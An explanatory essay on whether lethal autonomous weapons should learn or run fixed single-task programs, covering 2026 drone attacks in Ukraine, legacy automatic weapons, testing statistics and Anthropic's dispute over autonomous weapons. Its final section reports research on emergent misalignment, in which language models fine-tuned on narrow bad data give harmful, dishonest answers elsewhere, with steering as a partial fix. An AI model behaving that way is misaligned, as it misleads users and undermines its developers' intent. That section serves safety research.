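# Should robots that can kill be programmed to learn, or restricted to fixed single-task programming?

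## What it means for a weapon to learn or to be fixed

Lethal autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. Simple versions have long defended ships and bases, as guns and missiles with automatic modes for attacks that arrive too fast for a person to react. Newer ones rely on machine learning, in which software takes its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Governments have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. Part of the argument is over whether a machine that can kill should be allowed to learn, and if so, at what stage and across how many tasks. Some people would permit only fixed programs for a single task. Others would let a machine learn one task and then freeze its software, while others would let it keep learning in the field. Still others hold that no machine should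 kill, whatever software it runs.

The closest thing to an agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is in a report that the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes paragraph 25 of the report, which covers any combination of weapons and technical components capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In ICRC (2026), a working paper on the July draft of the report, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the paragraph workable and principled. The definition is not law. In November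 2026, states agreed only to spend two more years developing an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The wording does not mention learning or artificial intelligence, so a weapon with no learned component can meet it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same point about autonomous weapons in general. The wording is also broad because it depends on what a combination of parts can do. The essay in EJIL: Talk! points out that a sensor or an analysis program elsewhere in a network might count as part of the weapon simply because it can supply data for targeting. This matters for the question of learning because the learning component could run on a server a hundred kilometres from the explosive.

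### A drone, a box and half an hour

The example for the arguments that follow is an imaginary drone that a brigade sends to find and strike self-propelled guns, which are artillery pieces that drive on their own tracks or wheels. The operator chooses the kind of target, the search area (5 km by 5 km) and the time limit (30 minutes). Nobody approves the strike after launch.

The drone still meets the definition even though the operator makes these choices. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes a note that a system still counts when a human sets the parameters of the target. The same draft calls for states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and the example has most of these limits. Even so, the operator cannot tell beforehand which parts of the area the drone will search or what will be parked there. At 20 metres a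 second, it would fly 36 km in its half hour, and if its camera takes in a strip 200 metres wide, it would cover about 7 of the 25 square kilometres.

International humanitarian law, the law of war, places three duties on whoever orders an attack. Distinction requires the attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. According to the GGE on LAWS draft, these obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The commander therefore still owes these duties when the drone's software takes over part of the checking, and must be able to rely on the software for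 that part.

### Written rules and learned parameters

A programmer could give the drone a rule to treat an object as a self-propelled gun if it is longer than 6 metres, carries a tube longer than 4 metres and has a hot engine. In a hand-written program like this, a person sets every condition, and a second person can read the conditions and object to one of them. But a camera produces pixels, and nobody has a list of pixel conditions that reliably identifies a tube longer than 4 metres in mud, in low sun and under netting.

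Machine learning gets round this. The programmer writes the form of a calculation and leaves the numbers in it open. Those numbers are the parameters, and training sets them. Suppose, far too simply, that the software reduces each object to two measurements between 0 and 1: x₁ for how much it looks as if it has a long barrel, and x₂ for how hot its engine is. It then computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

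and treats anything above 0.5 as a gun. The parameters are w₁ and w₂, and they start at 0.2 and 0.4.

The trainers now show it a real self-propelled gun, with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5. The score comes out at 0.36, although the right answer is 1. To put a number on the mistake, take half the square of the gap, E = ½(score − 1)², which is about 0.205. The gradient of E, written ∇E, is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the error would grow if that parameter grew. Here the entries are −0.512 and −0.32. Both are negative, so raising either parameter would shrink the error. The learning step does that:

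new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the error

or, in symbols, w_new = w_old − η∇E(w_old), where η is the step size. With η at 0.5, w₁ rises to 0.456 and w₂ to 0.56. The same gun now scores 0.64, and the software recognises it.

The step also changed how the software scores objects the trainers never showed it. A tractor with its engine running might have x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. Before the step it scored 0.38, safely below the threshold. After the step it scores 0.55 and counts as a gun. The trainers can correct this by showing the software the tractor with the right answer, 0. One such correction lowers the tractor's score to 0.32, but it also brings the real gun's score back down to 0.499, just under the threshold. Real training repeats the step over huge numbers of pictures and parameters until such conflicts mostly settle. Nobody writes a rule about tractors at any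 point, so somebody has to test the software on tractors to find out how it classifies them.

### Four arrangements

The arrangements in dispute differ in when the learning step runs.

A hand-written program never learns, whereas a frozen model learns before use and then its developers lock the parameters. A frozen detector gives the same picture the same score in the first minute of the flight and in the thirtieth, as a written rule would, so in that sense it is fixed too. People who call for "fixed" weapons do not always say whether they include frozen models. It is a separate question whether this consistency lets a commander foresee what the drone will do in the field against a real enemy. Most AI systems in general are frozen; Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary first published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute,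 calls them static and contrasts them with "continual learning" systems, which update after deployment.

Software with frozen parameters can still have memory. The drone may keep a map of the ground it has covered, and skip a field in minute 20 because it searched that field in minute 5. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, changes its answers when a user types new instructions. In both cases, what came earlier affects the behaviour without changing any parameters. The distinction between memory and learning can blur, but for a weapon the practical test is whether the crew could wipe the memory and get back exactly the software the testers had.

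Retraining between missions most resembles ordinary software maintenance. Crews collect footage from the front, people label it, developers retrain the model on their own computers, and the next batch of drones flies with the new version. The model is frozen during each flight, but over a summer these updates may turn the drone into a rather different weapon under the same name. Anyone who claims that a weapon is frozen therefore needs to specify the version and date. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) observes that military institutions developed around hardware that they define once, buy and maintain, not around assets whose abilities a software update can expand a week later.

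Learning in the field, which engineers also call online or continual learning, means the step runs aboard the drone or within its network during the operation. In the worked example, a person supplied the right answer during training. Over the box no one does, so the software must work out its error from other evidence: whether the munition hit what it aimed at, whether the infrared camera agrees with the ordinary one, or its own most confident guesses. An enemy can tamper with that evidence through camouflage, deception and electronic warfare, as the commentary in Homeland Security News Wire warns.

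It also matters which part of the drone learns. Identifying, selecting and engaging are separate jobs, and one aircraft can combine a learned detector for recognising guns, a written rule for choosing among three of them and a written boundary that it may not cross. Software that adjusts in flight to a gusty wind is learning in the field, and so is software that adjusts how it recognises a gun. Only the second can make the drone treat a tractor as a target, though the first can still send a warhead to the wrong place. In either design, the goal usually stays as people set it and only the means change. The GGE on LAWS draft focuses on the mission. It would have states ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, and it lists "real-time machine learning" as one way that might happen.

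### How many tasks

Task scope is the range of inputs, actions and goals that a machine is built to handle, and it is independent of whether the machine learns. A mine is fixed and narrow. It responds to one input, pressure, with one action. (Whether a mine "identifies" anything is debatable, and the GGE on LAWS draft left open the possibility of excluding some types of system from its definition.) A large language model with locked parameters is also fixed, but it can summarise a report, write code or describe a photograph, depending on what a user asks. The example drone could keep learning throughout its half hour and remain narrow if it learned only what self-propelled guns look like.

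The phrase "fixed single-task programming" thus combines two restrictions, and a person can want one without the other. The table shows their combinations. Two of its entries are attacks that became known in 2026, during Russia's war against Ukraine.

| When the software learns | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never (hand-written program) | A mine; the example drone with written rules | No clear weapon example, since people would have to write the rules for every task |
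| Before use only (frozen model) | The Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia; probably the Ukrainian test drones | A large language model with locked parameters |
| Between missions (retraining) | The example drone with a new detector every month | A language model that its maker replaces with updated versions |
| During the mission (learning in the field) | The example drone, if it adjusts its detector in flight | A general-purpose model that updates itself as it operates (hypothetical as a weapon) |

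Scope is a matter of degree, which two columns cannot show. "Self-propelled guns" is narrower than "armoured vehicles", and "whatever threatens the brigade" is so broad that it barely describes a task. A weapon with a single task can also have a very broad class of targets, as in the Ukrainian case.

### Two attacks reported in 2026

The Ukrainian attack became public on 10 June 2026, though Small Wars Journal dates it to around mid-2024. Ten small drones flew towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and attacked in what their developer called "Terminator mode". Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist report, gives the fullest description. The drones covered three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, programmed to destroy everything their recognition software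 detected in a set area. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and one wrecked truck.

The claim is plausible but unverified. Its only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy organised. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. No video of the attack exists, so the link between the drones' own target selection and the deaths is an inference from what the later flight found. The people who drew that inference have a product to sell. Kokhanovskyy also said that wider use did not follow, because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. This makes it slightly less likely that he was exaggerating.

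There is physical evidence for the attack in Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the city and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of a New York Times investigation, lists the reasons Ukrainian specialists concluded that no human was steering. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none gave off a radio signal. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. The one from Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so the specialists could examine its stored terrain images and the code that showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

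Operators had sent the drone to that gas station, where it was to pick a final target by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the system had reportedly trained on propane tanks, and that it failed to get round a building and blew up nearby before reaching them. If the account is right, the software flew badly near people on the way to a target that its operators had chosen in the middle of a city, rather than mistaking three people for a target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, remarks that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim, which is also true of the example drone.

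The absence of any radio link is strong evidence against remote control. It is less certain how the onboard software made its final choice, because the only public accounts of its code come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war. Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product, but their article did not include the wreckage of the drone that killed people. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) is suitably cautious, reporting that experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

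Nobody has shown that either weapon learned in the field. The commentary in Homeland Security News Wire covers both attacks and states that they are not cases of AI adapting to battlefield data. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who also discusses both, writes that machine learning systems have an "ability to adapt in real time", which could lead a reader to think that these drones were learning as they flew. A frozen detector reacts to each new camera frame without changing its parameters. Everything public about the Molniya, including the list of target categories in its code, is consistent with a frozen detector. Too little is public about the Ukrainian quadcopters to do more than presume the same of them. Ukraine has said that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, so Russian developers had two months when they could have retrained the software between flights. If they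 did, the July drone belongs one row lower in the table.

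## The case for fixed programs that do one task

The strictest of the proposed limits would let a machine use lethal force only if people had written every condition in its program, and had written them for a single task. It would rule out weapons that change during use, to which China has objected in the Geneva talks, and frozen models too, because nobody wrote their parameters. Supporters of this limit can give four reasons why a commander could rely on a hand-written program:

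1. Everything the weapon does traces back to a condition that a person wrote.
2. Other people can check those conditions one at a time before anyone uses the weapon.
3. A commander who knows the conditions and the place can foresee what the weapon will do there.
4. An error recurs whenever the same circumstances do, so testers can find it, and a programmer can repair it by changing the condition responsible.

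Learned software does badly on the items at the top of this list. Anyone can read the two parameters of the detector in the earlier example, but neither number is a claim about guns that a reviewer could dispute. Learned software is also harder to repair. Correcting the detector's mistake about the tractor pushed the real gun's score back below the threshold, whereas a programmer can rewrite one condition in a fixed program without changing the rest.

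To predict what a weapon with a fixed program will do, people need to know the place where it will be used as well as its rules. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes a definition on which an automated system's output "is predictable if the set of rules under which it operates is known". Its simplest example is a landmine with one rule, to detonate if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. A person can know that rule without knowing who will step on the mine. SIPRI adds that programs this simple work only where their sensors can observe everything that matters.

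### Why the program must also be narrow

According to SIPRI, control systems do only what people programmed them to do, however complex the program. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a 2008 report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney call much the same belief a common misconception. Both can be right, because a computer only carries out its instructions, but teams write programs of millions of lines that no single member knows in full, and the parts can interact in ways that nobody tested. The argument from written rules is therefore good for small programs but poor for large ones.

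The number of cases to check also grows quickly as a program takes on more tasks. A rule with five yes-or-no conditions has 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers, and a reviewer could go through all of them in an afternoon. If the same machine has four tasks with five conditions each, and the answers for one task can affect another, there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. The best reason to restrict a fixed program to a single task is that people can finish checking it.

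In *Killing Made Easy*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey says a cruise missile might count as a robot because it can change course after launch, but its only purpose is to strike and destroy a target. He contrasts it with newer battlefield robots, which can carry several weapons and act flexibly once they arrive, so commanders need not decide in advance how to use them.

Sharkey's contrast between cruise missiles and robots combines two differences. A cruise missile has one job, and a person has chosen its target. The example drone also has one job, but it chooses its target from whatever objects it finds in 25 square kilometres, so in that respect it is like the robots. Sharkey thinks that no robot can tell combatants from civilians, whoever wrote its software, so he is not defending fixed programs as such.

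### Rules from above and behaviour from below

Lin and colleagues compare two ways of getting a military robot to behave ethically. A top-down design turns principles into fixed rules that the robot obeys. In a bottom-up design, the robot tries different actions and learns from feedback which are acceptable, somewhat as a child does.

Both robots with fixed rules and robots that learn fail in unfamiliar situations. A robot with top-down rules may do something horrible because it follows them in circumstances its programmers never imagined. A robot with only learned behaviour has no rule to fall back on in situations outside its experience, and its learned patterns don't explain why it acted. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend combining some fixed rules with some learning.

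Lin and colleagues reject purely fixed programs, but their report supports much of the case for narrow ones. They observe that when a robot works in a very limited context, its designers may be able to foresee every situation it will meet and program the right response to each. In 2008, robots for specific military jobs were also much closer to being built than general-purpose ones. For these robots, Lin and colleagues would start with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when to fire.

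The report also argues that if people could predict what a robot would learn, they would program it that way in the first place. This goes too far, because a trainer may have good evidence that a detector recognises 98 guns in 100 without being able to write down how it does so. But the argument is right about what a commander loses, since nobody can know in advance which two guns, or which tractors, the detector will get wrong.

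### Five conditions for the drone

Suppose a programmer tightens the earlier three-condition rule, so that the example drone may attack an object only if all of these are true:

- it is inside the search box;
- it is at least 200 metres from any building on the stored map;
- it is between 6 and 12 metres long;
- it carries a straight tube longer than 4 metres;
- its engine is at least 15°C warmer than the ground around it.

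The drone now meets three objects, all inside the box and far from any building. The measurements are invented.

| Object | Length | Tube | Engine above ground temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working gun, engine off for an hour | 7 m | 5 m | 36°C | Attack |
| Burnt-out gun, cloudy morning | 7 m | 5 m | 0°C | No attack |
| Farm tractor, engine running | 5 m | None | 45°C | No attack |

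All three results are correct. Anyone can explain why the tractor is safe. Every condition must hold, so a hot engine cannot make up for a missing barrel. It could in the learned detector, which added the two measurements together.

The heat condition becomes less reliable as the day goes on. Suppose a working engine is 60°C above its surroundings when the crew switches it off, and the difference after t hours is 60e^(−t/2). The difference falls to 15°C after 2 ln 4 hours, or about 2 hours 46 minutes, and from then on the drone will not attack a gun that could fire at any moment. Meanwhile, the sun warms the dark steel of the wreck to 18°C above the grass, so the drone attacks it, wasting a munition and endangering anyone sheltering behind it.

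The programmer could raise the threshold to 30°C. That spares the wreck, but a parked gun now cools below the threshold after 2 ln 2 hours, or 1 hour 23 minutes, half the time it took before. A gun that burned an hour ago may still be hotter than either threshold. No single threshold separates working guns from destroyed ones, because heat is only an indirect sign of whether a gun works.

Whether the drone attacks the tractor also depends on what the tractor is towing. A tractor with a grain auger, a long steel tube on wheels, may measure 10 metres and have a 7-metre tube and a hot engine, so the drone attacks. Because the rule is written out, investigators can trace the error to the tube condition, and the programmer can require the tube to rise from a turret without changing the other four conditions. But somebody has to think of augers first, or a drone has to hit one. The rule also has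 no condition for a crew that has climbed out to surrender, although the law protects them.

### How ship guns and mines pick a target

Rules about this crude have controlled real weapons for decades. Software that recognises targets automatically has existed since the 1970s, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017). In the same year, SIPRI found that machine learning in weapons was still at the stage of experimental research.

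Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that American warships use as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) states that the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a threat, then assesses whether it has destroyed it. It has one radar for searching and another for tracking, and the current version adds an infrared camera. The usual descriptions of its firing criteria mention only motion: whether the object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* reports that an older version, in automatic control, ranked the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and opened fire at about 3,600. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 18 seconds and reaches the ship 12 seconds later, so a crew has little time to deliberate.

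CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, held a torpedo in a container anchored to the sea floor. It compared the sounds its sonar picked up with a library of acoustic signatures. If a sound matched a hostile submarine, the container released the torpedo, which homed in on the submarine. The library came from data, but the mine did not work out its own criteria from that data, and people could inspect the entries. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that the risk of a wrong target was extremely low because there were no civilian objects underwater, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Such a narrow design also becomes outdated. The National Academies, which advise the US government on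 science, listed CAPTOR as obsolescent and noted that it was designed for the fast, deep-running submarines of the 1970s.

The third weapon, the BLU-108, is used on land. It is a canister that comes down by parachute, fires a small rocket that makes it spin and rise, and throws out four warheads. Each warhead detects heat with an infrared sensor and a vehicle's profile with a laser. CNAS reports that a single bomb carrying 40 of these warheads can attack vehicles across an area of about 460 by 150 metres, and that American forces used it in Iraq in 2003 "with devastating effect". Sharkey concludes that over a civilian area the same warheads would destroy buses and cars. The program is fixed and simple, so the user can foresee that result and must prevent it by choosing where to drop the bomb.

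Crude signatures are good enough at sea and in the air because few other objects there share them. In discussing navigation, SIPRI observes that both environments are mostly uncluttered and follow well-understood physics, while land is full of obstacles and unpredictable people. The point also applies to recognition. Suppose a rule picks out 80% of real targets and wrongly picks out 1% of civilian objects. At sea, with three targets and one civilian object, it would pick 2.4 targets and 0.01 civilian objects on average, so about 0.4% of its choices would be wrong. On land, with three targets and 150 civilian vehicles, the same rule with the same error rates would pick 2.4 targets and 1.5 civilian vehicles on average, so about 38% of its choices would be wrong because there are more civilian objects to misidentify.

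### Recognition in clutter

The main objection to hand-written programs is that nobody can write down how to recognise a target in clutter, a problem that machine learning avoids. The five conditions for the drone were written as if "a tube 5 metres long" had already been identified. If a learned detector measures the tube, the program is no longer entirely hand-written. SIPRI says more generally that programming by hand fails where the task and the surroundings are too complex for a person to model completely. Lin and colleagues conclude that robots in complex military situations must learn, because nobody can program them for every eventuality.

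The difficulty is worse for people than for guns. Sharkey imagines the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" and asks what a programmer would put in place of "civilian". The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, which no sensor measures. Sharkey also reports a proposal by John Canning, a US Navy engineer, that machines should target only other machines. Sharkey answers that it is rarely possible to target a weapon without also targeting the person using it. The example drone has this problem because a self-propelled gun normally has a crew inside.

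Supporters of fixed programs can accept all of this and reply that such weapons should stay out of cluttered places. On their view, if people cannot write a rule for a place, the place is unsuitable, and a machine that learns a rule nobody has read is no improvement. Something like this has been common practice. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, describes the older sensor-triggered weapons as mostly defensive, often fixed in one place near their operators, and limited to set kinds of target.

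The United States once applied the same caution to a weapon similar to the example drone. After the 1991 Gulf War, the American military developed LOCAAS, a small flying munition, to hunt for missile launchers. It could search about 160 square kilometres and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. CNAS reports that it passed its tests, but that defence leaders never fielded it. Even with a fixed library and a narrow task, they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing over open land was too high, especially across larger areas and on longer flights.

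If an army keeps these weapons away from clutter, its enemy can put guns out of their reach by parking them under trees beside a village. A target area that was empty at launch may also have a column of refugees in it 20 minutes later, and a drone without a radio link cannot be called back.

If a crude rule is safe because the sea is empty, a good frozen detector would be safe there too, so restricting where a weapon operates gives no reason to prefer written rules. The reason to prefer them has to be that people can read them. That reason is strongest for weapons like Phalanx, whose few conditions refer to things that radar measures directly. But a reviewer could read all five conditions for the drone over farmland, agree with every one, and still approve a weapon that attacks a tractor with an auger.

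## The case for machines that learn one task and are then frozen

The five written conditions failed on a grain auger because the programmer had not thought of augers. Trainers can fix this by showing a detector enough pictures of augers, but nobody can then read what the detector learned. People who would let a machine learn one task before use, and nothing afterwards, therefore check it by testing instead of reading its rules, as supporters of written rules do. Before any brigade flies the drone, developers measure how often its frozen detector is wrong about self-propelled guns and things that look like them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, calls this kind of software narrow AI. Narrow AI learns a specific task, holds "a correspondingly very limited body of knowledge", and already has uses in lethal autonomous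 weapons.

Freezing ensures that a machine flies with the same software the testers measured. But a large language model with locked parameters is frozen too, so the case for single-task machines has to rest on their narrowness.

### Why a narrow task should be safer

A narrow machine takes in fewer kinds of input that could mislead it. The drone's detector receives only pictures from one camera, pointed down at one kind of terrain. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes general-purpose models as able to handle unstructured text, images and audio. A model that reads might treat words painted on a barn roof as an instruction, while the detector would register them only as light and dark shapes. Its testers therefore have to consider only pictures, although paint can still fool it. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence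 into Weapon Systems*, reproduce an example in which someone misleads an image classifier by wearing a picture.

A single-task drone also has fewer ways to act. Its detector produces one number for each object, and the drone then attacks or keeps searching. A language model on a brigade's network could send orders, edit a list of targets or write a report that persuades an officer. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) argues that developers can limit what a system can do even if they cannot read its parameters. He wrote about very advanced AI in general, not weapons, and proposed building it as many separate services that each perform a bounded task. He says that skills far from a system's task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent", because skills take up parameters and computing time, and developers who must limit both will remove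 whatever does not help with the task. A drone's small onboard computer imposes tight limits on both.

The trainers of a single-task machine can specify exactly what they want. If the machine detects self-propelled guns, two people can usually agree on whether a picture shows one, and the trainers can score the detector against their answer. Nobody has a set of correct answers for scoring a machine meant to "help the brigade win". Rules are also harder to write for systems without a stated purpose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues that general-purpose systems share only technical properties, such as size and computing power, so rules for them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A rule for the detector could set the maximum rate at which it mistakes tractors for self-propelled guns.

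Drexler would also put limits on space, time and scope into the goal itself, along with a cost for using resources and for unintended effects on people. For the drone, one could write

V = G − aR − bH

where G is the number of guns it destroys inside the box within 30 minutes, R is the resources it uses, H is the harm to anyone or anything else, and a and b set how much each cost counts. Software that maximises V gains nothing by waiting until minute 40 for a bigger convoy, because G no longer counts. But if b is zero, it also has no reason to spare a farmer standing 20 metres from the gun. Limits on the goal take away the reward for distant effects. To prevent harm close by, the developers need a positive b and a sensor that can detect the farmer.

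### How much testing is enough

Suppose testers try the detector n times under one set of conditions and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, so 300 trials without a mistake let the testers say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the drone must work over four kinds of ground, in three kinds of light and two kinds of weather, the 24 combinations require 7,200 trials, which an army could manage. A machine with 50 such tasks would need 360,000, and more if its handling of one task affected another. These figures hold only if the test pictures resemble what the drone encounters in use.

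*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this reasoning. It asks for performance benchmarks specific to each task, and says that as systems become more advanced and do more things, they tend to be more brittle, meaning that their performance drops quickly outside familiar conditions. It also describes Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting munition from the 1980s, as predictable because its tracking functions are simple. But the paper does not argue for narrow scope as such. It says that developers who keep tuning a system for one narrow setting can make it perform worse in others, even those its training data covered.

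The number of trials also depends on the task staying the same. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) traces how the range of targets for loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at something, has widened since about 2015. Harpy attacked only radars. Later munitions could attack armoured vehicles, and some could find particular people by facial recognition. A manufacturer could call each of these a single task, but few civilian objects give off a signal like a radar's, whereas a man who left the army last year has the same face he had as a soldier. An army that restricts its weapons to one task therefore has to list the targets that task includes and repeat the tests when it adds to the list.

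### What limits the damage

The drone carries one warhead, searches 25 square kilometres and flies for 30 minutes. If its detector mistakes a tractor for a gun, the result is one explosion, inside the search area as long as the navigation works. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) explains more generally why such limits matter. He describes the most dangerous AI as combining high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In the chapter "Engineering the future", he considers systems with only one of these properties the least problematic, and those with two more widely useful but riskier. He would prevent all three from being combined at a high level.

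By this measure the drone is autonomous but not general, much like Aguirre's example of a bot that bids in auctions. But the measure doesn't account for the warhead, which makes an armed drone far more dangerous than an auction bot even if their software is equally simple. Aguirre claims only that narrow systems are not inherently unsafe, and he names life-and-death decisions as a place where automation is likely to break moral or legal rules. He gives a reason to prefer a narrow weapon to a general one, but he doesn't give a reason to build either.

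He also asks that autonomous systems come with guarantees limiting what they can do. By a guarantee he means a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. The drone's best guarantee comes from its hardware. It carries only one warhead, so the probability of a second attack is zero, and nobody needs to understand the detector to believe this.

A drone with a single warhead has the same limit whether it carries a narrow detector or a general-purpose model, so the limit does not by itself favour the detector. It matters to the comparison because armies want general-purpose models for larger jobs, such as choosing targets for many weapons at once.

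If one model assigns 1,000 targets a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it causes an average of 20 mistaken strikes a day, the same as 1,000 separate drones with that error rate. If the mistakes are independent, there will be between about 11 and 29 of them on 19 days out of 20. But the 2% could instead be the daily chance that the model misreads something every assignment depends on, such as the date of a map. It would then make no mistakes on 49 days out of 50 and 1,000 on the other, which still averages 20 a day.

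Frozen drones have some of the same weakness, because all drones with the same version have the same parameters, so an auger that fools one is likely to fool them all. Feldman and colleagues warn that developers often have only one "best" model for a set of data, which makes it a single point of failure, and they want militaries to use several different models for the same job. The warhead limits the damage from one drone, but an army would also have to restrict how many drones fly with the same version of the detector to limit the damage from that version.

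### General-purpose models in the Iran war

A similar comparison arose in 2026, when the United States and Israel fought Iran. The news agency IANS, citing the Washington Post, says that the American military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In an AFP report published by Gulf News, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says that the Americans attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day. Neither account describes the chatbot launching or steering a weapon. If people approved each strike, the chatbot was a source of advice and does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

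The value of that approval depends on how much time reviewers have. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. With 20 officers on duty at any moment, each could spend nearly half an hour on a target, but with two, each would have less than three minutes. Neither report gives the number of officers or the model's error rate. In the AFP report, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks what supervision would show that an operator is exercising judgement rather than rubber-stamping the machine's recommendation. If reviewers approve nearly everything, their review does little to keep the model's mistakes from reaching the weapons.

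Anthropic's chief executive had already refused to supply the company's model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote on 26 February that the armed forces used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work, but that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He added that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make the systems more reliable. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced the problem to "basic unpredictability" in today's models.

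The department wanted no such exception. Fortune (2026) reported a day earlier that the department had asked Anthropic to allow use of its models "for any lawful purpose", and that Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, had called Amodei a liar who wanted to control the military personally. Michael's objection was about who should decide, and it does not address the claim about reliability. Amodei's statement gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot use it to check that claim. But he had a commercial reason to claim the opposite, since the department was threatening to drop Anthropic from its systems.

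His doubts apply to models that are already frozen when customers use them. If he is right, freezing a general-purpose model's parameters does not make it fit to choose and attack targets by itself.

Others have also tried language models in command posts. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues list Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from the Chinese military, as systems that their makers had demonstrated for work such as command, targeting and writing reports. The researchers call for a ban on "AI generals", AI systems that give orders to human soldiers. They argue that language models invent facts and express misplaced confidence, and that people tend to trust them too much when they sound fluent. As worded, the ban would cover a model that orders a platoon to attack a village but not one that sends 50 drones to do it, although drones, unlike soldiers, could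 not question the order. The drone attack would still fall under the stricter oversight that the researchers want for any AI that helps to direct lethal force.

### Narrow training of a general model

An army might answer Amodei by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means training it further on one task. The model would have a single assigned task, but it would still contain everything else it had learned, and experiments on language models suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far beyond the task it was trained on.

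Emergent misalignment is the term researchers use when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also gives answers on unrelated topics that are harmful or dishonest in ways its developers did not want. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with showing that training on insecure computer code or risky data can have this effect. The paper also reports a replication with Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on risky financial data.

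The researchers also tried to undo the damage by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations while it runs. They took the numbers that corresponded to honesty in the undamaged model and applied them in two ways, which the paper calls StTP and StMP.

| Version of the model | Misaligned rate | Mean alignment score | Honesty on the MASK test |
|---|---|---|---|
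| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning on risky financial data | 40.7 | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, with StTP steering | 24.2 | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned, with StMP steering | 20.8 | 60.6 | 74.6% |

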